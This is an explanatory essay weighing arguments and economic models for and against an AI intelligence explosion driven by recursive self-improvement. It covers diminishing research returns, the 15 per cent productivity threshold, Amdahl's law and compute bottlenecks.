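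However, an AI system does not have to develop in isolation like an abandoned child. Companies train language models on enormous amounts of text, so the models start with much of what people have written down. Chalmers points out that engineers could also give an AI a robot body and other intelligent systems to interact with. Written text leaves out many practical skills, but AI research takes place mostly on computers, and researchers publish much of what they learn.

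Yudkowsky also argued that needing some experience does not mean needing a lot. People developed the board game Go over thousands of years. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played against itself for three days and became far stronger than any human player. So a machine can sometimes replace centuries of culture with a few days of practice. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program could play millions of games without waiting for anything outside the computer. Its improvement was also fast at first and then levelled off, so even at Go it was not an intelligence explosion.

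### Do self-improving systems explode in practice?

Chollet also argued that self-improving systems are already common and don't explode. Factory robots help make better factory robots, and investors can reinvest their profits. Science is the closest comparison to self-improving AI, yet in his view physicists achieved about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. He thought that when one part of a system improves, another part holds the system back.

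Yudkowsky replied that improvement need not be steady, since world economic output has grown exponentially. This is a good answer to Chollet's claim that self-improving systems cannot achieve exponential progress, but it does not help show that an intelligence explosion will happen, because exponential growth has no singularity. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress has been steady, but he blamed badly run human institutions, which he would not expect to hamper a single machine. He may be right, but he gave little evidence.

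Yudkowsky was more persuasive on whether human brains slow AI research down. He guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had to use the same computers, progress might become 50 times faster rather than a thousand, because they would still have to wait for experiments. He thought that making the computers a thousand times faster, with the researchers unchanged, would make progress at most five times faster. These numbers are guesses, but it would be very surprising if faster thinking made no difference.

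In the AI Podcast episode *François Chollet*, Chollet accepted that recursive self-improvement is real and that one can speed up any problem-solving process, but he expected some other part of the system to become the bottleneck. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore mainly about how much faster AI research could become before that happens.

### Is there a single scale of intelligence?

Kevin Kelly, the *Wired* editor who criticised Kurzweil's chart, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence is not a single quantity. He thinks there are many kinds of thinking, and that no species is best at all of them. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do. Riemer and Peter similarly deny that there is a single ladder. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* uses the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of a "savant" AI,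 which is superhuman at some tasks and far below human level at others. It rejects the common assumption that AI must progress from narrow abilities to human-level intelligence and then to superintelligence.

Chalmers anticipated this objection and restated his argument without using the word "intelligence". He needs only some ability that helps its possessor create systems with more of the same ability. Programming is a plausible example, since a good programmer might write a program that is even better at programming. That ability could explode even if there were no such thing as general intelligence.

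This reply still allows for an explosion, but perhaps a narrower one than Good imagined. People care about AI mainly because of what else it might do, such as curing diseases or fighting wars. An explosion in programming ability would affect these only if better programming also led to better medicine or weapons. Chalmers suggests that the link could be indirect, because an AI that excels at designing other AIs might build a separate system for medical research. But the designer would have to know what that system needs to learn, which it might not be able to work out from inside a computer.

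In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh pointed out that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. Chess programs have been better than people for decades, but they cannot write better chess programs. This is a good reason not to expect an intelligence explosion from just any superhuman machine, but it does not rule one out from a machine that is superhuman at AI research.

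### Could intelligence be near its limit?

Kelly and Walsh also doubt that intelligence can keep increasing. Kelly argued that nothing else in the universe seems to be infinite, so it would be odd if intelligence were. Walsh noted that some problems are too hard for any computer that engineers are likely to build. For example, a program that has to check every possible selection from a list of n items takes 2^n steps, so each extra item doubles the work. If a computer can handle at most 60 items, one a thousand times faster can handle only about 70, and one a million times faster about 80.

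Machine intelligence must have limits, but they need not be close to the human level. Yudkowsky compares the argument that limits rule out an intelligence explosion to saying that a supernova is harmless because it is not infinitely hot. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the highest intelligence possible. Human brains run on about 20 watts and have to fit through the birth canal, and neither restriction applies to a data centre.

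Walsh's example also matters less than it seems, because people rarely need perfect solutions to such problems. A delivery company can save a lot of money with a good route even if it never finds the best one. Chess is too complicated for any computer to solve completely, but computers still beat human players. Walsh thought that machines might surpass people without a singularity, if human programmers did much of the work.

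### Can a finished model improve itself?

Riemer and Peter also object that a trained AI model is fixed. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. After training, the company normally leaves the weights unchanged. A model may solve a difficult problem one day and have no record of it the next, unless somebody has saved notes and included them in its input. If nothing a model does changes the model, it is hard to see how it could improve itself.

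Recursive self-improvement can happen across successive models, even if no single model changes. One model can write code, run experiments and prepare training data for the next, which engineers then train and use in its place. Chalmers's argument already took this form, since each of his machines creates a separate and more intelligent successor. Evolution works in a similar way, since a species changes over generations even though no animal can rewrite its own genes.

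The objection is right about one possible source of delay. A human researcher learns a little from every failed experiment, while a fixed model may repeat its mistakes until the next round of training. Companies can shorten the wait by training an existing model further instead of starting again, but nobody knows the limits of this approach.

### How large would each gain be, and how quickly would it come?

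None of these objections rules out an intelligence explosion. AI that matches or surpasses people seems achievable in principle, at least in the abilities that AI research requires. But the proportionality thesis remains unproven. Chalmers admitted that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on it, and he was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article focused on it.

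The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out that a series of shrinking improvements may approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument assumes improvements of at least a minimum size. That is true, but it does not show that AI systems will achieve them. The table compares three patterns of improvement, each starting from an ability of 1 with a first gain of 10 per cent.

| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 50 | Generations needed to reach 100 |
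|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%… | 2.6 | 117 | 49 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%… | 1.33 | 1.56 | about 60 billion billion |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%… | 1.21 | 1.21 | never |

In the middle row, the tenth gain is a tenth as large as the first, the hundredth is a hundredth as large, and so on. Ability has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that the lack of a limit hardly matters. An explosion therefore requires the gains to stay large as well as the loop to continue.

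They also have to come quickly. If every gain is 10 per cent and each generation takes a year, growth is exponential, and ability takes 49 years to increase a hundredfold. Now suppose that better designers also work proportionately faster, so each generation takes 1/1.1 times as long as the one before. Ability after t years, at the end of each generation, is then

11/(11 − t)

This is hyperbolic growth. It reaches 100 in about 10.9 years and becomes infinite after 11. The proportionality thesis alone does not produce this result, because it does not specify how long each generation takes. Chalmers had to also assume that more intelligent machines would run on much faster hardware.

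In practice some step, such as training the next model, will always take time. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the time each round of the loop takes falls rapidly towards zero. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. In the example above, if no generation could take less than a month, growth would eventually become exponential again, but ability would then triple every year, which most people would still consider explosive.

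Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts much slower progress. It argues that recursive self-improvement can take off only if AI models can keep producing better models, each gain leads to a larger one, and the process doesn't lose efficiency over time. The article accepts that AI will become central to its own development and have large effects on society, but it predicts that friction will weaken all three conditions, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

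This disagreement is about whether AI researchers would improve faster than their problems get harder, and logic alone cannot settle it. Each better AI researcher starts with harder problems, because its predecessor has already solved the easier ones. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, expects the difficulty to grow faster. Economists have tried to measure the same two effects in other fields by comparing the number of researchers with how much progress they made.

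## Do ideas get harder to find faster than AI improves at finding them?

AI progress would keep speeding up by itself only if AI systems got better at research faster than the research problems got harder. Most of the evidence on how quickly problems get harder comes from industries where people did the research, but some economists have also tried to measure it in AI research.

### Falling research productivity

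For about half a century, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a computer chip roughly every two years, but they needed more and more people to do it. Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that each doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They treat growth as the product of two things:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

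The growth rate of chip density stayed about the same while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell to about an eighteenth of its old level, halving about every ten years.

Bloom and colleagues found declines in research productivity in every industry they examined, including farming and medicine. The same pattern appears across the American economy, where the number of researchers has grown 23-fold since 1930 without faster economic growth, according to *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas*. The article compares this to a car that burns more fuel without speeding up. Ideas may be getting harder to find, but there could also be a problem with how people organise research. If so, AI researchers might avoid some of it, since they would not spend months applying for grants.

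Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, found that economists mostly agree about the data but disagree about what to call the result. On the usual measures, a constant amount of research does not produce constant growth. But EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes a study by Teresa Fort and her co-authors of more than 40 years of American company records. They found that companies were getting, if anything, more ideas per dollar of research, and that these ideas helped the companies grow as much as before. It is unclear why the whole economy did not then grow faster. Perhaps companies increasingly use new ideas to win customers from one another, which makes the winner grow but adds little to total output.

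### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves applied a similar argument to AI in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that as scientists learn more about a complicated natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more elaborate theories to make further progress, an effect they called the "complexity brake". They thought engineers could not build a machine with human-level intelligence without understanding the brain in detail, and that the brake would make gaining that understanding very slow.

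Kurzweil replied that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks, because it has to fit into the human genome. By his estimate, the genome contains about 50 million bytes of information after compression removes the repetition, and about half of that describes the brain. Many commercial programs are larger. He concluded that the brain must build its enormous number of connections by repeating a few basic patterns.

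Kurzweil's calculation puts an upper limit on the length of the instructions, but short instructions can be very hard to understand. The genome also needs a living cell to carry out its instructions and years of experience to fill the brain with knowledge. Both sides were wrong about what AI needed, since engineers have advanced it without first understanding the brain. A similar brake could still slow AI research.

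*Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* lists several signs that human researchers are finding new ideas harder to reach: inventors are older when they make their great inventions, they specialise more narrowly, and they work in larger teams. One explanation is that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. AI systems would avoid much of this delay, because a company can copy a trained model, whereas every human student has to start from the beginning. But if ideas are harder to find because the easy discoveries have already been made, AI systems would face the same difficulty.

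### An equation for new ideas

The economist Charles Jones proposed a simple equation for the production of ideas in 1995, and most economic models of an intelligence explosion now start from it. Leaving out a constant, it is

new ideas per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If it is 0.5, they produce only 41 per cent more, because some duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing exponentially. If β is 1, they add the same amount each year, so the percentage growth rate halves every time the technology doubles.

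With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above 0 makes growth slow down. Human societies have got round this by training more researchers. AI companies could do it much faster. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and let A be the efficiency of the software. If A doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L is proportional to A. The equation then becomes

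new ideas per year = A^(1+λ−β)

and the growth rate, which is this divided by A, is A^(λ−β). It rises as the technology improves if λ is greater than β, or in other words if

r = λ/β

is greater than 1. The ratio r is the *returns to research effort*, the number of times that efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

The table shows what this means if the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. For simplicity, it sets β to 1, so r equals λ.

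| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 23% longer | equally long | 29% shorter |
| Second doubling | 7.4 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| Tenth doubling | 39 months | 6 months | 8 days |
| Time for ten doublings | 15 years | 5 years | 19.8 months |
| Time for infinitely many | no limit | no limit | 20.5 months |

Only the right-hand column leads to a singularity. Even at 0.7, where the loop is too weak to cause one, software becomes about a thousand times more efficient in 15 years without any more chips or people.

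The right-hand column also slightly overstates the speed of the explosion. If β is 1, an r of 1.5 requires λ to be 1.5, but two researchers can hardly do more than twice the work of one. A more realistic way to get the same r is to set λ to 1 and β to two thirds. Each doubling then takes 21 per cent less time than the last, and the whole series takes about 29 months.

This model is about the number of AI researchers a company can run, and it treats them all as equally clever. Toby Ord calls this a "labour explosion" in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, and thinks it may understate what AI could do, because the researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. (Ord uses the letter r for something else, the exponent 1 + λ − β. It passes 1 at the same point.)

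### Ideas can get harder to find without preventing an explosion

The chip industry is the standard example of falling research productivity, yet its r is far above 1. Chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year while the number of researchers grew by about 7 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 5. Ideas did get harder to find, since β was greater than 0, but slowly compared with how fast chips improved. Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the American economy as a whole correspond to an r of only about a third.

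Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, described in 1985 what might happen if computers did the work of improving computers. Suppose the first doubling of their speed takes two years. The digital researchers then think twice as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the whole series takes four years. Solomonoff ignored the growing difficulty of the research. Including it, with an r of 5 and λ set to 1, lengthens the series to about 4.7 years. Falling research productivity would therefore hardly delay this explosion. The explosion is implausible because faster researchers would still have to wait for people to build chip factories.

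David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* gives falling research productivity a much larger role. He argues that an intelligence explosion requires growth to keep accelerating for a long time, but past research suggests that even steady growth takes more and more effort. He is right that believers in an explosion need to explain how it would overcome this falling productivity. But the chip industry relied on human researchers, whose numbers grew much more slowly than the performance of the chips they designed. In an explosion, the number of researchers would grow as fast as the technology. Thorstad's conclusion requires β to be greater than λ, and his evidence shows only that β is greater than 0.

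He also points out that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear improvements in what computers can do. In chess, for example, programs gain a roughly similar number of points on the Elo rating scale each time their hardware doubles in speed. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) published a related argument against Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. If machine design is like chess, so that the speed of improvement depends on the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence will grow only slightly faster than linearly.

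However, the Elo scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so if a program gains points at a steady rate, its odds grow exponentially. Ord points out that nobody knows which scale is natural for intelligence. Progress can therefore look exponential or linear depending on an arbitrary choice of scale. The number of AI researchers a company can run does not have this problem, which is one reason economists prefer to model software efficiency.

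### Estimates for software

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho tested several ways of estimating r in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). For Stockfish, a chess program whose developers keep detailed public records, they estimated an r of about 0.8. At that value, progress would have slowed if chess programs had written their own improvements, but 0.8 is close enough to 1 that modest errors in the data could change this conclusion.

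Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson were more optimistic about the strength of the loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They concluded that if AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and speed up progress significantly. Their main evidence included an estimate of about 1.4 for image-recognition software. Davidson and Tom Houlden later adjusted for differences between past research and an automated laboratory, and reached a middle estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

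The range includes both accelerating and slowing progress. If β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months, an r of 1.2 would mean infinitely many doublings in just under four years. With an r of 0.4, each doubling would take about 50 per cent longer than the last. Chess and image recognition are also narrow tasks, and AI research might not resemble either. Laboratories hired more researchers and bought more computers at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from the researchers.

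### Why an explosion would stop early

No real process could follow the right-hand column of the table to the end. The tenth doubling takes eight days and the twentieth takes about six hours. A company would have to design, train and test a new generation of software in that time, and the next one even faster.

Ord argues that such equations make a singularity look too easy because they treat improvement as continuous. In practice an AI system helps only once it is finished. So he requires the time for each round of the loop, which he calls the *generation time*, to fall towards zero fast enough that the total time is finite, while the total gains are unlimited.

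For example, suppose that the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The first thousand generations take about seven and a half years and the first million about 14, but the total time grows without limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many have happened. If each generation instead takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years. Even tiny gains are then enough for a singularity, provided that they add up without limit.

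An AI agent can already rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but this changes very little of the system. Training a large model takes months, and designing new machines for making chips can take decades. If any essential step takes some minimum time, growth cannot become infinite, no matter how large r is.

Ord therefore expects an explosion, if there is one, to go through several phases. Progress is exponential at first, with human researchers setting the pace. It speeds up as AI takes over more of the work and generations get shorter. Once generations cannot get any shorter, progress is exponential again, but much faster. Eventually it levels off as the software approaches some limit. The limit might come from the available data or the type of chip, and might be far below the highest intelligence that physics allows.

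Growth would keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite if new ideas per year were proportional to A × log(A), for instance because each AI researcher benefited slightly from having more colleagues. Kurzweil preferred this equation because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. A mathematical singularity is not essential to what most people fear or hope for. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster and then stopped accelerating it, laboratories would still make a decade of progress every year.

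### The 15 per cent threshold

Estimates of r come from the history of human-written software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to measure the loop in AI companies directly. Tom Cunningham, who works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published it in September with eight other economists. It gives a condition for *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even after human labour, computing power for training and other outside inputs stop growing. This condition is weaker than the one for infinite growth, and it might hold for only a few years.

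The condition multiplies three numbers together, and the loop sustains itself if the result is greater than 1.

1. **The return to research.** This is how much algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power is needed to reach a given ability) rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent. Efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues put the return at about 1.
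2. **The effect of efficiency on ability.** They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research institute Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. A 1 per cent rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.
3. **The effect of ability on research.** This is how much one more ECI point raises research productivity, and it is the number that economists know least about.

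If software becomes 1 per cent more efficient, the next model scores 0.065 points higher. If each point raises research productivity by about 15 per cent, the laboratory's research effort then rises by 1 per cent, which makes the software another 1 per cent more efficient. Above 15 per cent per point, each improvement is larger than the last.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored only one ECI point higher than Opus 4.7. For the loop to sustain itself, switching to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

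Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough estimate of the actual effect. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. At that time it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. By April 2026, technical staff at Anthropic said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, a 1 per cent improvement leads to a further improvement of just under 0.6 per cent, then another of about 0.3 per cent, and so on. The total is about 2.3 per cent, so the loop more than doubles the original improvement but does not sustain itself.

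The 9 per cent is probably too high, and Cunningham and colleagues say so. People are not very good at judging how much a tool speeds them up. The survey also asked about staff's work, but research output depends on computing power as well. In a METR survey, technical workers reported smaller gains, of between 1.4 and two times. The table shows how much difference the smaller gains make over the same 16 points.

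| Gain in productivity | Gain per ECI point | How much stronger the loop would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff) | 9% | nearly 2 times |
| 2 times (METR survey, top of range) | 4% | 3 to 4 times |
| 1.4 times (METR survey, bottom of range) | 2% | about 7 times |

The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is getting stronger. If the whole fourfold gain had come over the last eight of the 16 points, the gain per point would be 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. So an average below the threshold is weak evidence about the latest models.

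The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they cite other estimates that range from 1.5 to ten times, depending on model size and which improvements are counted. If efficiency rises tenfold each year and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the optimistic 9 per cent would exceed it. If efficiency rises only 2.5 times, the threshold is about 18 per cent. Research effort may also be growing much faster than it was. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power spent running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If progress did not speed up to match, the return to research has fallen and the threshold has risen.

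Cunningham and colleagues have probably found the right things to measure, but their numbers cannot yet settle the question. AI companies could help by publishing how much they spend on staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Even good measurements would leave some doubt. Ord shows that a loop's strength over a limited period cannot prove that an explosion will or will not follow, because the loop could later weaken or get stronger.

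### Naam's estimate

Ramez Naam, a technologist who doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion, argued in September that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. The lower end of METR's survey would imply a figure in that range, so much of the gap between his estimate and the more favourable ones could depend on how far one trusts researchers' accounts of their own productivity.

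Naam expects AI to do research autonomously at some point, but does not think this alone would produce runaway improvement. Autonomous researchers would still face diminishing returns, and he thinks overcoming them would take a major conceptual breakthrough. He also doubts that autonomy is close. According to OpenAI's own records, its models completed only 86 per cent of research tasks without human help, even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. If a project consisted of 20 such tasks and any failure ruined it, the models would finish only about 5 per cent of projects. A model that could notice and repair its mistakes would do much better.

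In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam looked at experiments on whether large numbers of AI agents working together can make up for their individual weaknesses. He found that extra agents speed up work but add less and less on harder problems, and may eventually add nothing. He thinks λ in the growth equation is low. If it were 0.3, ten thousand times as many researchers would produce ideas only about 16 times as fast, and β would have to be below 0.3 for the loop to run away. Naam admits that there is less experimental data than he would like, and it comes from current models, which may be worse at working together than later ones.

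The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are also sceptical. They accept that AI progress has sped up, but found that laboratories have paid more for each unit of it. They also estimated an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

This is what one would expect from other industries, but rising costs do not show that r is below 1. They also depend on the unit used to measure progress. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a tenfold rise in efficiency adds about 15 ECI points from any starting point. A laboratory that relies on computing power alone needs ten times as much for each further 15 points, so every point takes more computing power than the last even if no idea has become harder to find. Garicano and Imas have a good argument against expecting progress to get cheaper by itself.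 How relevant it is to an explosion depends on whether AI improves at research faster than the costs rise.

### Is AI research like mathematics?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews scientists and AI researchers on his podcast, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers were at most a couple of years away. He expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. Until a few months earlier, he had thought this would take most of a decade. He also cites a November measurement by METR that found faster progress at Anthropic.

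His argument starts with mathematics. In 2023, language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but by late 2026 they were solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for generations. Patel thinks they improved so fast because a computer can check the answers. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that checking a solution is often much easier than finding one, so a model can attempt huge numbers of problems and its developers can train the next version on the successful attempts. A computer can also check some results in AI research, such as whether a change to a program makes it run faster or whether a new training method produces a more accurate model. So Patel expects AI to get better at research in the same way.

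He adds that current AI systems work about ten times as fast as people and do not need to sleep or take weekends off. He estimates that each automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human researcher.

This is a good reason to think that AI could quickly become an excellent researcher, but it does not by itself answer the objection from diminishing returns. A fiftyfold increase in research labour multiplies the output of ideas once, by 50^λ, or about seven if λ is 0.5. After that, progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement in the researchers is large enough to make up for the harder problems ahead. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, training on checkable tasks might raise the effect of each ECI point on research productivity from 9 per cent to well over 15. Patel's comparison with mathematics makes that more plausible, but nobody has measured it.

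AI research is also only partly like mathematics. A computer can check a proof in minutes, but the only sure way to find out whether a new design works in a very large model may be to train one. Some ideas take far longer to confirm. Patel's *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, discusses how Copernicus's model of the solar system at first predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's. A training program that rewarded only accurate predictions would have rejected it, but people kept working on it for reasons they could not have written down as a test.

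AI will therefore probably speed up some parts of AI research much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with the basic design of models. This could produce a "growth spurt" that soon ends. If two steps in training use equal resources, and AI cuts one to almost nothing but cannot improve the other, training becomes about twice as efficient and then stops improving. Some processes are also close to their limits already, such as a program that uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity and so can at most double its speed.

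An explosion could also stay within the checkable fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which help in the rest of the economy. The loop requires only narrow abilities. Robin Hanson, the economist who described history as a series of growth modes, argues similarly in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* that a country that trained its people mainly in mathematics would not get rich by selling mathematical advice, because the world does not need very much of it. Hanson suspects that intelligence consists mostly of many separate skills, so a machine that had mastered a few would still have to learn most of the others one by one.

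Patel accepts part of this. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he said he had argued for the previous year and a half that current models lack basic learning abilities, and that this makes them less productive. He thinks it is wrong to conclude that a model such as GPT-6 could do all office work. His forecast requires automated researchers to find out how to give their successors the missing learning abilities. Such a discovery about learning may be harder to check than a proof.

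## Could computing power, data, experiments or people hold AI progress back?

Economic models of an intelligence explosion often treat research labour as the only input to AI research. But researchers also need chips for experiments, data for training models, and a way to decide what is worth trying. Any of these could become a bottleneck, meaning that a shortage of it would limit progress however plentiful the other inputs were.

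### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only those parts of a program that the processors can share. Engineers now express his point as a formula, Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster that share gets. If AI makes 90 per cent of research work instantaneous, research as a whole gets only 10 times faster. If AI makes 95 per cent of the work 100 times faster, research as a whole gets about 17 times faster.

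| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share goes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Faster machines soon stop helping unless they also take over more of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a model of AI research. Each time the technology doubles, each chip does more research, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by a fixed proportion. Suppose people must do 10 per cent of the work today, and each doubling halves that share. The maximum speed-up from faster machines then rises from 10 times to 20, then 40. An explosion is possible in the model even though people remain a bottleneck at every stage. But the model leaves out the computing power that experiments require, which may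 be harder to replace than human labour.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the amount of slow work is fixed, but researchers can often change it. If thinking took almost no time while experiments stayed slow, researchers would think more about each experiment and run fewer of them.

### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are *substitutes* if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and *complements* if it cannot. Gas and electricity are substitutes for a baker who can heat an oven with either. Flour and ovens are complements, because a second oven is little use without more flour.

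Economists measure how easily firms can replace one input with another using the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when the inputs' relative price changes by 1 per cent. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is zero, firms need the inputs in fixed proportions.

Tom Davidson applied a standard economic equation to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose that research labour and computing power matter equally, and that the number of AI researchers grows without limit while computing power stays fixed. If σ is below 1, research can never go faster than

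2^(σ/(1 − σ))

times its present speed.

| σ | Highest possible speed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | no ceiling |

Estimates from other industries mostly imply a low limit on how much extra researchers could speed up AI progress. Epoch AI, which doubts that software alone could drive an explosion, cited an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would make progress only five or six times faster.

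### Weak links

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal, called an O-ring, failed in cold weather. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory after the O-ring. According to the theory, doing most tasks very well is worth little in many kinds of work if one task goes wrong.

Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this idea of "weak links" to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, the tasks in an economy are complements. When machines take over a task, it becomes cheap and people spend a smaller share of their income on it, as happened with growing food. The tasks that machines cannot do become relatively expensive and hold back the rest. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The economy gets closer and closer to full automation, but its growth settles at a steady rate, and workers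 still earn about two thirds of all income.

Research works the same way in the model. A single burst of automation speeds it up once, and then the number of human researchers sets the pace again. If automation continues, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so growth is permanently faster but still steady. Output becomes infinite at a finite date only if machines take over every research task and ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. This result depends on σ being below 1. If σ is exactly 1, automating about half of the tasks in research and production can sometimes be enough.

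Charles Jones, who devised the equation for new ideas, often points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) adds that few people in 1970 would have predicted such cheap computing together with only 2 per cent growth.

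Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to quantify weak links in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023. Better machines helped mainly because companies kept finding more tasks for them. If AI continues this pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

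These figures are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks companies had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". The date of the explosion depends heavily on the pace of automation. Bayesian Investor expects machines to take over the remaining tasks much sooner, and so predicts in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that growth will reach at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model, by Davidson and three economists, in which a singularity can happen despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Weak links would therefore delay explosive economic growth for as long as some essential task still needed people.

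### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers often cannot tell whether an idea works until they have trained a model with it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing power for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training of the models it released. A million new AI researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments on.

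*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to measure σ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu collected estimates of staff, wages and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to labour over those years, so they could check how much the companies changed their mix of the two.

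Two versions of the analysis gave opposite results. The first used raw computing power and estimated σ at 2.58, which means that computing power and labour were strong substitutes. An explosion would then be possible under the usual condition, that the returns to research effort are above 1. The second used the number of experiments each company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and estimated σ at −0.10. σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. More researchers would then achieve almost nothing without more large experiments, and software alone could explode only if ideas got easier to find as the technology improved.

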